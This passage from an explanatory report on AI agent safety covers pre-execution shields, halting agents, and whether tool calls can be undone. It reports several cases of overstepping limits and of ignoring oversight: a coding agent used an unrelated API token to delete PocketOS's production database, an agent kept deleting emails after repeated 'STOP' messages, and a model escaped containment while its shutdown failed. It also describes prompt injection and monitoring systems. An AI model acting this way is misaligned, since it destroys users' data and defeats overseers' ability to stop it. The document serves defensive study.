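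Without the shield, the hidden instruction succeeded in 31 of 39 attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model at the lower randomness setting. The shield blocked the injected delete in all 39, and the model's success rate at its real task stayed at 55.3 percent. With the shield, the 3-billion-parameter model's task completion rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent. It tended to change permissions too early, and when the shield refused the call, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, at the same setting, started every episode with the forbidden chmod and never completed the task. In all these cases, the shield blocked the first call of a harmful route, which kept the agent two calls away from harm.

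These models are tiny compared with the ones that companies used as agents in 2026, and they only had to name one of six tools. The certificate doesn't depend on a model's size, because it covers the worst controller that obeys the shield. But a more capable agent with real tools could find kinds of harm that no predicate records, such as writing a script that deletes files only when somebody else runs it. The sandbox didn't allow harm of this kind, so it could not test whether an engineer's predicates would be complete enough in practice.

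### The part of the assumption that logs cannot test

The certificate depends on the Markov assumption that, given the predicates and the action, nothing else in the transcript affects the odds of what happens next. Baheri and Wei check this by testing whether the previous state still helps predict the next one. It did not help for any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid, or for any of the 15 in the file system. When they removed the predicate that recorded confirmation, 4 of 7 pairs failed, so the test can detect a missing predicate.

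The test only covers pairs that occur in the logs. The harmful routes never occur there, so the assumption remains untested where an error would matter most. The test also goes back only one state, so it could miss a dependence on something earlier. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the test, the grid's logs had too little data to check any pair. They conclude that the test can refute a set of predicates but never certify one.

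They also calculate that if the Markov assumption fails and the history can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the certified risk over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. The grid satisfies the assumption by construction, yet sampling noise alone produced a measured shift of 0.14. Allowing for a shift of that size over 16 calls could add as much as 1.12 to the certified risk, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, the certificate would guarantee nothing. Logs of this size therefore can't rule out violations large enough to undermine a certificate of 0.072.

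### Is stopping always safe?

Engineers have to prove that a vehicle's fallback keeps it safe, whereas Baheri and Wei assume that HALT is safe. A gate that refuses any action that looks doubtful also assumes that refusing is safe.

Refusing an action can cause harm when a transaction is half finished. Suppose an agent moves $1,000 between two accounts by making one call to withdraw the money and another to deposit it. If a gate allows the withdrawal but refuses the deposit, the money is in neither account. Chen and colleagues surveyed existing safety mechanisms for agents and found none that treated a whole task as one unit to commit or recover. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that a gate can prevent a wrong action but cannot force a right one, so the remaining failures are omissions. In their review of recovery methods, Wang and colleagues cite evidence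 that the same intervention rescues some runs and disrupts others.

A gate can allow for this by checking, before the withdrawal, whether stopping right after it would be safe. Let H be the set of states in which stopping does no harm. The gate lets an action run only if F(x, a) ⊆ H. A separate withdrawal fails this test, but a single call that makes the whole transfer can pass. Baheri and Wei's method can currently always find a certified shield, because a table that permits only HALT has zero risk. If HALT could do harm, it would need its own outcome probabilities, like any other action, and some tasks might have no shield that met the budget.

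An unsafe stop destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the specification for the units that measured the rocket's orientation required them to shut down after any software exception. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off caused an exception in the backup unit because a number was too large for its 16-bit format. The active unit ran the same software and shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

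The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, in which case a healthy backup would take over. HALT has a similar weakness, because it hands control to a person, which helps only if someone is available who can finish or undo the work in time.

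In some tasks, doing nothing is itself harmful. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which doctors had asked a specialist for advice. A hypothetical response that did nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 percent of the cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 percent for the AI systems. A gate that refused every recommendation would therefore have done worse than the worst system. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the systems' severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six language models, whose average scores were at least 0.79 for harm by omission and at most 0.61 for harm by action.

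Both benchmarks measure medical advice, and Wu and colleagues drew on cases where a doctor already thought the patient needed more help. Inaction probably does much less harm in most tasks people give to agents. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that instructing agents to quit when a task looked risky or ambiguous made them substantially safer, with little loss in performance. An engineer still has to work out what stopping would do in each task and make sure the agent actually stops. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that in five of six widely used agent frameworks, another action could take effect while the run was supposedly paused for approval.

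### Points of no return in vehicles

Vehicles also have actions that nobody can take back. The eCFR's *§ 1.2 Abbreviations and symbols*, part of the US aviation rules, defines V1 as the highest speed during takeoff at which the pilot can begin to stop and still do so within the required distance. V1 is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue after an engine failure and still reach the required height in time. If an engine fails below V1, the fallback is to brake. Above V1, braking could take the aircraft off the end of the runway, so the fallback is to continue the takeoff on the remaining power. The right response to an engine failure can therefore change within a few seconds.

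Many accident investigators call V1 the "takeoff decision speed". Lacagnina (2011), in *High Time to Redefine V1*, points out that US regulators had dropped this name because it misled people. The published stopping distances assume that the pilot takes the first action at V1, so the pilot must already have decided by then. As in the braking example, reaction time uses up part of the margin. Passing V1 is irreversible, but the aircraft approaches it gradually, and a pilot who watches the airspeed can see it coming. A check that reads only the state can therefore still give warning.

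Releasing a bomb is more like sending an email, because a single action can cause the harm. The aircraft may be flying safely, and nothing in its speed or height shows that the next action could kill the wrong people. U.S. Marine Corps training material on air strikes near friendly troops therefore puts a check before the release. Under the most restrictive form of control, the controller gives the clearance "cleared hot" only after seeing the target, making sure from the aircraft's line of attack that the strike won't affect friendly forces, and confirming that the aircraft has the target or its marker in sight. The check covers the action and the state together, because the same release could be acceptable on one line of attack and disastrous on another.

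Whether a strike can be stopped after release depends on the weapon. *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, US military doctrine on such strikes, lists a new discussion of aborting after launch among its changes, which suggests that crews can still call off some weapons in flight. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, requires systems that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or get further input from an operator. An unguided bomb can't do either once it is falling, so any such check has to come before release.

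Software can also change slowly enough for a monitor to work. In one of Al-Eryani's simulated phone networks, the load drifted so slowly that a monitor could ignore the controller's commands and still switch to a strong enough fallback in time.

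## Can an AI agent be stopped in time once it has started?

As with a vehicle's monitor, stopping an AI agent works only if somebody notices the problem, decides to act and halts the agent before the harm is complete. The records of two incidents from early 2026 are detailed enough to time these steps. In one, a single call did the damage in about nine seconds. In the other, an agent kept deleting emails for minutes while its owner told it to stop.

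### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in a test copy of the company's system, using the programming tool Cursor and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

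The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent used it in one command asking Railway to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production database, the live data that customers relied on. The call took nine seconds and also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

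Shutting down the agent five seconds into the deletion would probably have changed nothing, because Railway's servers already had the request and could complete it without the agent. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, confirms that the API ran such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them. (On Railway's website, customers could reverse a deletion within 48 hours.) The nine seconds were therefore not a recovery margin. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but stopping the agent could have helped only before it sent the command.

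A monitor would have had to act earlier. The agent needed at least two calls to do the harm, one to read the token and one to use it. A monitor that tracked the agent's permissions could have intervened between them, but only if it had a record of what the token allowed. Crane says that PocketOS did not know what the token allowed. He also complains that all of Railway's tokens carry full powers, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious.

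A cruder rule, pausing the agent whenever it picks up a credential from outside its task, would have worked without that knowledge, though it would probably interrupt some harmless work. The pause would have to be automatic, because an agent can make its next call within seconds of reading a file.

The last chance to stop the deletion was the command itself. It contained the word "volumeDelete", which a simple filter could have caught. But it identified the volume only by a string of characters, so a person asked to approve it could not have told from the text whether the volume held test or live data. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, though a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent also quoted an instruction against running destructive commands unless the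 user asked for them, but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction.

PocketOS got its data back. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered everything, and Tom's Hardware also covered the recovery. He explained that Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

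Another Railway customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did. An employee told that customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Crane could not reverse the deletion at PocketOS, but Railway could, so whether the action was irreversible depended on whose means and authority were considered.

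### Three minutes in Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had more time to react. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and told it not to act until she said so. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

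Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens a long transcript so that the model can keep working with it. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue says that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. It then began deleting emails. A screenshot shows that she asked it what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini to stop it there.

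*Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. A stop that worked at 6:01 would have saved everything the agent deleted after that.

Yue noticed the problem and decided to act while there was still something to save, but her way of halting the agent failed. Her messages could stop the agent only if the model read and obeyed them, whereas a runtime monitor takes control without the model's cooperation. She explains in her post how the agent lost the first instruction, but not why the later ones had no effect. The program may have held them until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have read them and carried on.

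Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The model's program did deliver this message, and the agent acknowledged it but then ran more commands.

In Yue's case, the deletions might have continued even if the model had obeyed an instruction to stop. One of the agent's commands carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a single command contained the whole loop, it could have kept deleting emails after the model stopped, and somebody would have had to end it separately. An agent can put a long series of small deletions into one call, and a monitor that checks only between calls can't interrupt them.

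### What a 35-second halt covers

A more reliable stop acts on the software around the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and can stop the models running in the company's research, including those in training and testing. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, describes the company's wider safeguards, which include keeping models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research.

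*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the halt works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and blocks the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored temporarily in a cache, and OpenAI is trying to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software blocks all such requests until the system works again.

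The model cannot ignore this stop as OpenClaw could ignore Yue's messages. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a September 2026 case at OpenAI in which an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

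The figure also leaves out effects already under way. Cutting off a job's output does not recall a request the agent has sent or stop a script that can run without the model. This matters less inside a sandbox, because researchers can discard most of what happens there. Control Room covers only research jobs, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services, so a company whose agent is deleting its live data cannot count on a halt within 35 seconds.

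A simple calculation shows how much a faster halt is worth. Suppose an agent deletes r files per second, people or monitors take d seconds to notice and decide, and the halt takes another h seconds. The number of files lost is

r × (d + h).

If the agent deletes two files per second, and it takes a minute to notice the problem and decide to stop the agent, then another 35 seconds to halt it, 190 files are lost. An instant halt would save 70 of them. If noticing and deciding take 15 minutes, the agent deletes 1,870 files, and an instant halt would still save only 70. When halting already takes only seconds, faster detection usually saves more than a faster halt.

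The formula applies when the harm consists of many small losses. A stop can therefore limit a long run of deletions or purchases, although it can't restore what is already gone. If a single call deletes everything, neither d nor h matters once the service has accepted that call. A stop may still prevent a second mistake. Abdelwahab warns that an agent tends to keep going after an error, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it.

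### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give the people overseeing a system a way to intervene in its operation or interrupt it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of this rule, specifies "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for judgement about what each system needs.

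This requirement does not yet apply as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that would assess compliance. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts start on 2 August 2028.

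Annex III includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A general coding agent or email assistant would probably fall outside it, so even after 2027 the stop-button rule would not cover most agents like those at PocketOS and in Yue's inbox.

Article 14's wording suits a machine that becomes safe when it stops moving. It assumes that the system is still in the recoverable set when somebody presses the stop button, meaning that it can still reach a safe state. An agent halted halfway through a bank transfer has not reached a safe state. At PocketOS, halting the agent after its call would not have saved the database. Article 14 also sets no maximum time for the halt. It requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output, but this does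 not give them a way to unsend an email.

But the stop button is only one of the measures in Article 14. The article requires oversight to match a system's risks and autonomy, and a regulator could reasonably read this as requiring a check before any action that could not be stopped in time. The article already requires such a check for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

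### How often does this happen?

Publicised incidents show that these failures are possible, but not how common they are. Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, a developer's blog post, lists four deletions of live systems in ten months. In one of them, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many agents had access to live data during those months and how many deletions went unreported.

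Failed stops are also more likely to make the news. If Yue's first message had worked after three deletions, few people would have heard about it, so the published cases probably make stops look less effective than they are. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about losing a database. These biases make it impossible to tell from the news whether single calls or long sequences cause more harm.

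Reports of the best-known cases disagree on basic facts. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says thousands of emails disappeared from Yue's inbox, while the OECD's entry says hundreds. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* says the entire sequence at PocketOS took nine seconds, while Crane says the single call took that long. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data. A company would learn more about how well its own stops work by halting agents at random points in test runs and counting the effects that still go through than from these reports.

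## Which AI actions cannot be undone?

When somebody stops an agent too late, the damage lasts only if nobody can undo what the agent did. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi describe what an actor needs to restore an earlier state exactly. They also sort tool calls into five classes.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

An AI can restore the earlier state exactly only if a version history or a copy made before the action contains a complete record of that state. The AI must also already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

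PocketOS failed this test because only Railway could restore its data. An email to the wrong person also fails the test because an outsider has received it, even if the sender can delete it from the recipient's mailbox.

Waghmare and Sufi classify the effects of tool calls that succeed as requested, and do not cover malfunctioning tools. The deletion at PocketOS counts as a success in this sense because Railway deleted exactly the volume the agent named.

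| Class | Condition | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database record | Act freely |
| Restorable | The actor can put the exact earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can remove again | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
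| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Posting confidential text in public | Never act alone |

A call is classed by its least reversible effect, and an unfamiliar call counts as irreversible. A company can lower a call's class if it documents the reason, for example that its software saves a copy before every edit. If the software then fails to save the copy, the original class applies again. A company can't lower the class of a call that discloses information, because people still know what they read even if the company has a backup.

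### Messages

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. By then the supplier has acted on the offer, and neither the withdrawal nor any later call by the agent can reverse what the supplier did. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only protection is to control when outsiders can first see the offer.

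*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related distinction between what an agent knows and what it has changed in the world. A program can always roll back the agent's knowledge by cutting off the end of its transcript, but nobody can make a person forget an email they have read.

Researchers disagree about whether sending a message is irreversible when a second message can correct it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons, holds that an agent can offset a mistaken notification by sending a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. Whether a message can be undone probably depends on its content. A correction largely fixes a wrong meeting time, because readers only need the right one, but it can't make a disclosed salary confidential again.

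Many actions also send messages as a side effect. When an agent moves a meeting, the calendar may notify everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an action by whether the actor can reverse the main change, so the move could count as restorable even though the guests have read the notice. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts the notices would choose a higher class.

### Published content

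Anyone who can read a public page can copy it, and the publisher has no list of the copies. Researchers have measured this best for secrets such as passwords and API keys, which developers often publish by accident with their code. In *Leaked and Still Alive*, a study by the security company Truffle Security, Marshall followed more than 22,000 working secrets on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket.

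Developers most often tried to fix the leak by overwriting the file that contained the secret. This leaves the secret in the project's version history, where anyone with access can look it up. A few deleted the project or made it private, although scanning programs had probably copied the secret by then. Others rewrote the history, but the hosting site can still show a removed version to anyone who has its identifier. Truffle Security later also found working keys in AI training datasets, most of which were snapshots of public code.

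The one effective remedy for a leaked key is to have the service stop accepting it. Copies still exist, but they no longer give access to anything. Nothing similar can be done about a leaked medical record or business plan.

### Code

A tool that runs code can have any effect its permissions allow, so its class depends on where it runs. If a script deletes every file it can reach in a sandbox with no network connection and no credentials, the operator can rebuild everything from a saved image, so the deletion is restorable. If the same script runs on a server that holds a company's only copy of its data, the deletion is irreversible.

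Reading the code beforehand helps only partly. A database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can still change something if it calls a function that writes. Waghmare and Sufi therefore lower a call's class only if the call matches a narrowly defined safe form, not just because it contains no dangerous words. Their tests do not show that these rules can classify arbitrary code.

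Code can also leak data without changing any of it. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the project behind a common interface between agents and tools, a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access send out private data. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee against this.

### How many tools are irreversible?

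The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent discover and call tools that independent developers offer through programs called servers. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They classed 333 as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 (21.5 percent) as irreversible. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible.

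These figures count each tool once, however often agents use it. Irreversible actions seem much rarer when measured by use. Cosmic, a software company, reports on its blog that Anthropic found that 0.8 percent of agents' actions were apparently irreversible. Even at that rate, a task with 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one, if such actions were spread evenly across tasks. Agents' tool use has also shifted toward tools that modify outside systems, which grew from 27 to 65 percent of usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to research by Stein cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

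### What the tools' own labels leave out

An MCP server can attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, to each tool. They cover whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. No hint covers whether anyone can undo the call.

Model Context Protocol's destructive hint comes closest to marking actions that can't be undone, but the protocol's reference for programmers uses it to separate destructive changes from purely additive ones. Sending an email only adds a message, so a server could accurately mark it as non-destructive, although the sender can't take it back. Deleting a file is destructive, but easy to reverse if the agent has a saved copy.

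Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own classes to see how much this matters. They classed read-only tools as having no effect, and any other tools that deal with outside parties as irreversible. Of the remaining tools, they classed destructive ones as hard to recover and the rest as restorable. No combination of hints produces the compensable class.

They could compare 481 tools, and the hints gave 118 of them a different class from the registry's, stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. Ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible carried a read-only hint. If a company required approval for everything from the compensable class upward and relied on the hints, it would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry and require it for 41 that don't. The comparison can't show which label is right, because the registry's ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi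 prepared with AI help.

Many tools have no hints. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own computers. Only 195 started, and 58.8 percent of their 2,766 tools had no hints. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers in July 2026 and found no hints on 26 percent. But one publisher supplied 45 percent of all the tools they surveyed, and excluding it raises the share with no hints to 47 percent.

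Under the protocol, if a tool has no hints, the client (the program that connects the agent to the tools) should assume that the tool makes destructive changes and interacts with outsiders. But Model Context Protocol acknowledges that clients vary in how strictly they follow this default. A dishonest server can also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the specification requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server.

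### How reliable are the ratings?

Waghmare and Sufi also had a reviewer check a sample of 150 tools. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. He did not rate the other two tools because he had too little evidence of what they did.

Restorable and compensable tools are rare in the registry, but the sample included all of them. Most of the disagreement was in these two classes or the hard-to-recover class. The reviewer agreed with the ratings of 28 of the 34 tools with no effect and 30 of the 34 irreversible ones, but only 1 of the 31 restorable ones. He moved the other 30 to higher classes. If each class had the same match rate across the whole registry, overall agreement would be about 74 percent, compared with 51 percent in the sample. The ratings are therefore much better for distinguishing harmless reading from irreversible acts than for identifying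 actions an agent can safely take and then undo.

This was a weak test of the ratings, because the reviewer was Sufi himself. For 139 of the 148 ratings, he approved suggestions from an AI system in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI recommended the no-effect class for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi do not present the match rate as a measure of accuracy. Testing whether others would apply the classes in the same way would require several people to rate the tools separately, without seeing any suggestions.

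### Restorations that erased a colleague's work

The experiments on actual recovery are more informative because they compare what a tool's undo was supposed to do with what it did. In the simplest one, an agent edited a text file and the test software tried to remove the edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file worked perfectly if nobody else had changed the file. If a colleague had changed it after the agent's edit, restoring the copy erased the colleague's change in all eight trials.

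If a colleague edits a file after an agent does, undoing the agent's edit should leave the original file with the colleague's edit applied. Restoring a saved copy of the original erases both edits. Waghmare and Sufi tested two safer methods. The first restored the copy if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise did nothing. The second, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current file. If the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's and kept the colleague's. If both had changed the same line, it made no change and left the conflict unresolved.

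Git, a program that stores a project's history as saved versions called commits, had a similar problem. The usual command for undoing a commit moves the project back by one version. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, this command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. The command also failed to restore the markers of a merge that had been in progress. The registry lists committing as restorable, but that label needs conditions.

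In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and the test software removed it. This usually returned the database to its earlier state, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind. If a colleague had added a row to the new table, removing the table destroyed that row too. The database then matched its starting state, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed this as a perfect recovery.

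Updates to existing rows were different because the tool made each one final before returning, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. The test software could then reverse an update only if it had saved the old value, and it did so only if the row had not changed again.

The last experiment closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. When the software reopened the tabs, Chromium and Firefox restored drafts from plain text boxes, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost drafts from editors with formatting, and all three restored text that the page had saved after every change. The call to close a tab is the same each time, so no single class fits every case.

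Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, and each result comes from a few artificial files or drafts. The results therefore show how an undo can fail but not how often it does. The colleague never made changes during an undo, so the safer methods could still fail when two people write at once.

### How long an undo lasts

Many services allow an undo only for a limited time. Gmail lets users cancel an email for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds after they click "Send", according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, the email cannot be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Google describes a button in Gmail's own interface, so an agent that sends mail another way may not get this period.

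Deleting an encryption key takes much longer. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key from its key management service, and customers can cancel during that time. For keys in its payment service, the wait is 3 to 180 days. Once a key is deleted, nobody can decrypt the data it protected, as the AWS forum answer *Unable delete Route53 hostedzones* explains.

| Action | Time to undo or contain it | What survives afterwards |
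|---|---|---|
| Sending an email in Gmail | 5 to 30 seconds | The recipient's copy |
| Deleting a volume on Railway's website | 48 hours | Perhaps Railway's disaster copies, which the customer can't restore |
| Deleting a volume through Railway's API, as at PocketOS | None | Perhaps the same copies |
| Deleting an AWS encryption key | 7 to 30 days | Encrypted data that nobody can read |
| Deleting an AWS payment key | 3 to 180 days | No usable key |
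| Publishing an AWS access key on GitHub | About 2 to 5 minutes before somebody tries it | Copies of the key, which work until the owner revokes it |

An action can go from reversible to irreversible while an agent is working. *POLAR* (2026), a gate that checks for ways to reverse a call, does not count a time-limited undo once the limit has passed.

### The race for a leaked key

The time limit for a leaked key depends on how quickly strangers find it. Researchers measure this by publishing decoy keys that raise an alert when somebody tries them. In Marshall's test, strangers tried a decoy on GitHub 43 times in the first hour and one on GitLab twice. Nobody tried the one on Bitbucket in 48 hours. Marshall attributes the difference to how easily programs can search each site. GitHub, for example, publishes a live feed of new commits. He estimates that a developer on GitHub has about five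 minutes to act.

Other tests agree about GitHub but not about other sites. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports a test by the company Clutch Security in which attackers used keys from GitHub and Docker Hub, a site for packaged software, within minutes. Nobody used the keys posted on npm, a library of JavaScript code. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test by the company Cybenari in which the fastest attempt took less than a minute on npm, 127 seconds on GitHub and 6.9 days on Docker Hub. It is therefore not safe to assume that a key leaked on any particular site will go unused for days.

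Some people who try a key are not attackers. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted keys on GitHub, almost all the attempts to use them came from a single company. The tests therefore measure how soon somebody finds a key, which may be earlier than the first theft.

Software can revoke a leaked secret before an attacker uses it. Truffle Security built an automatic check that found and revoked a GitHub access token 12 seconds after a developer published it. People are usually far slower. Six months after Truffle Security reported the secrets it had found on GitLab and Bitbucket, 80.9 percent still worked. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that more than 64 percent of the secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

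According to daily.dev's summary of the GitGuardian report, 3.2 percent of commits made with the coding agent Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with a baseline of 1.5 percent. The agent may not be the cause of the difference, since people may use it on projects that need more keys.

### Reversible actions can do great harm

An action is reversible if the actor can restore what it changed, even if it causes harm in the meantime. For example, when a customer schedules the deletion of an AWS encryption key, AWS makes the key unusable immediately, though the customer has at least a week to cancel. Any system that needs the key stops working, and cancelling the deletion does not recover the lost time.

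A simple formula separates the two. If an action costs c dollars per hour until somebody reverses it, the reversal comes after t hours, and a loss of L dollars remains afterwards, the total harm is

c × t + L.

Suppose an agent schedules an online shop's key for deletion on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours. If the shop loses $2,000 an hour, the harm is $120,000, even though L is zero and every record is intact. Permanently deleting a test file worth $10 is irreversible, but the loss is only $10. A gate that required approval only for irreversible actions would require it for deleting the test file but not for disabling the shop.

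Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace a judgement of severity, but the classes partly include one. They put all changes to access, credentials and availability in the hard-to-recover class, even those that one command would reverse. Under this rule, the agent would have to ask before scheduling the key's deletion. However, the class then mixes actions that are hard to undo with actions that are easy to undo but dangerous while they last, and an operator who sees only the label can't tell which kind an action is.

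## What can a check before execution guarantee?

If an action can't be undone, a gate has to stop it before it happens. Computer scientists have worked out which rules a gate can enforce without exception. They depend on whether the gate can only stop a program or can also delay its actions, and on how well it can assess each action.

### Stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor has information about the steps so far and the next step, but not about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs.

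Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation occurs at a definite step and can't be repaired afterwards. Formally, if P is the set of runs that obey the rule, then P is a safety property if every run outside P has a step i such that no continuation of its first i steps is in P. Keeping a vehicle inside its safe set is a safety property because the violation happens when the vehicle leaves the set.

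One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not send anything after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and terminate the program if it then tries to send anything. The rule is enforceable but crude, since it would have blocked the merger email described earlier even if the recipient had been correct. The agent had to read two files to write that email.

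A rule that every customer who pays must receive the service is not a safety property, because the service could always still come later. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service after taking the money, but if the seller does nothing, there is no step to stop.

A monitor also can't enforce a rule against leaking secrets, because it observes only a single run. Whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks enforce something stricter, such as the ban on sending.

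### Holding actions back

A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which are monitors that can withhold a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. The monitor reports a withheld action to the program as done, and releases it once the whole sequence obeys the rule. Staging an AI agent's actions works the same way.

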